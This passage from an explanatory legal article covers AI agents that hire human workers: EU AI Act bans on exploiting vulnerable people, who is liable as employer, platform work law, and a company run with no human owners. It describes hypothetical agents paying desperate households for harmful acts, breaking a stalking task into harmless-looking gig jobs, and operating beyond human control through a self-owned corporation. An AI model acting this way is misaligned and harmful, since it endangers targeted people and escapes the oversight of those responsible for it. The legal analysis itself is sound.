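The second ban in Article 5 comes closer to covering an open payment. It forbids AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban doesn't require deception or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. A system that picked out households in desperate debt and offered them money for a harmful act might therefore break the law even if the offer were entirely truthful. The same offer to households with ordinary finances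 would probably be legal, although it would do the same damage to the wells.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind the courts, also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. According to the law's preamble, common, legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement and would have to investigate what the AI said and whom it chose, because paying people is not in itself an offence under Article 5.

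### When the employer is a program

An AI agent that hires people raises the question of who is responsible for it. According to a commentary in JURIST, the other party to a worker's contract could be the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the marketplace. The commentary argues that existing law isn't ready for such arrangements.

A worker hired by a company's AI agent can probably sue the company, if she can find out which company it is. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a person can form a contract with an automated program even if no human reviews the deal. The program's actions generally count as those of whoever uses it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's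 argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, though the case involved a customer rather than a worker.

Courts disagree about when people who work through an app are employees. According to JURIST, the UK Supreme Court gave Uber drivers the right to a minimum wage in 2021, largely because the company controlled their work closely, but an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. An AI agent that dictates every detail of a job would strengthen the case for treating the worker as an employee. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2026, presumes that workers are employees when a platform directs and controls their work, and requires human oversight of important automated decisions. A marketplace that merely introduces workers to requesters may argue that it does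 not direct or control the work. These rules protect workers from their employer, so even if they applied, they would not stop thirty well-paid workers from draining an aquifer.

Criminal law is hard to apply when a harmful task is split into jobs that are each harmless on their own. JURIST describes a requester who wants to know someone's daily routine. An AI agent pays one worker to note when the person leaves a building, another to photograph a second address, and a third to record which car is parked outside at night. None of the workers knows enough to be guilty of stalking. Prosecutors can charge the requester if they can show what he intended, but if he set only a broad goal and the agent came up with the surveillance, perhaps nobody had the intent the crime requires. Civil claims often depend on what someone should have foreseen, so they may become easier to win as more cases of agents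 causing harm become known.

An AI might also gain legal standing through a company of its own. JURIST describes a 1986 thought experiment by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, in which a company replaces its workers with machines, lets computers make its decisions and buys back all its shares, until no human owns or runs it. He argued that corporate law did nothing to prevent this, and that outsiders would hardly notice. Britain now requires every company to have at least one human director, and Delaware, where many American companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be human. But someone could be paid to serve as a director and sign whatever the program recommended.
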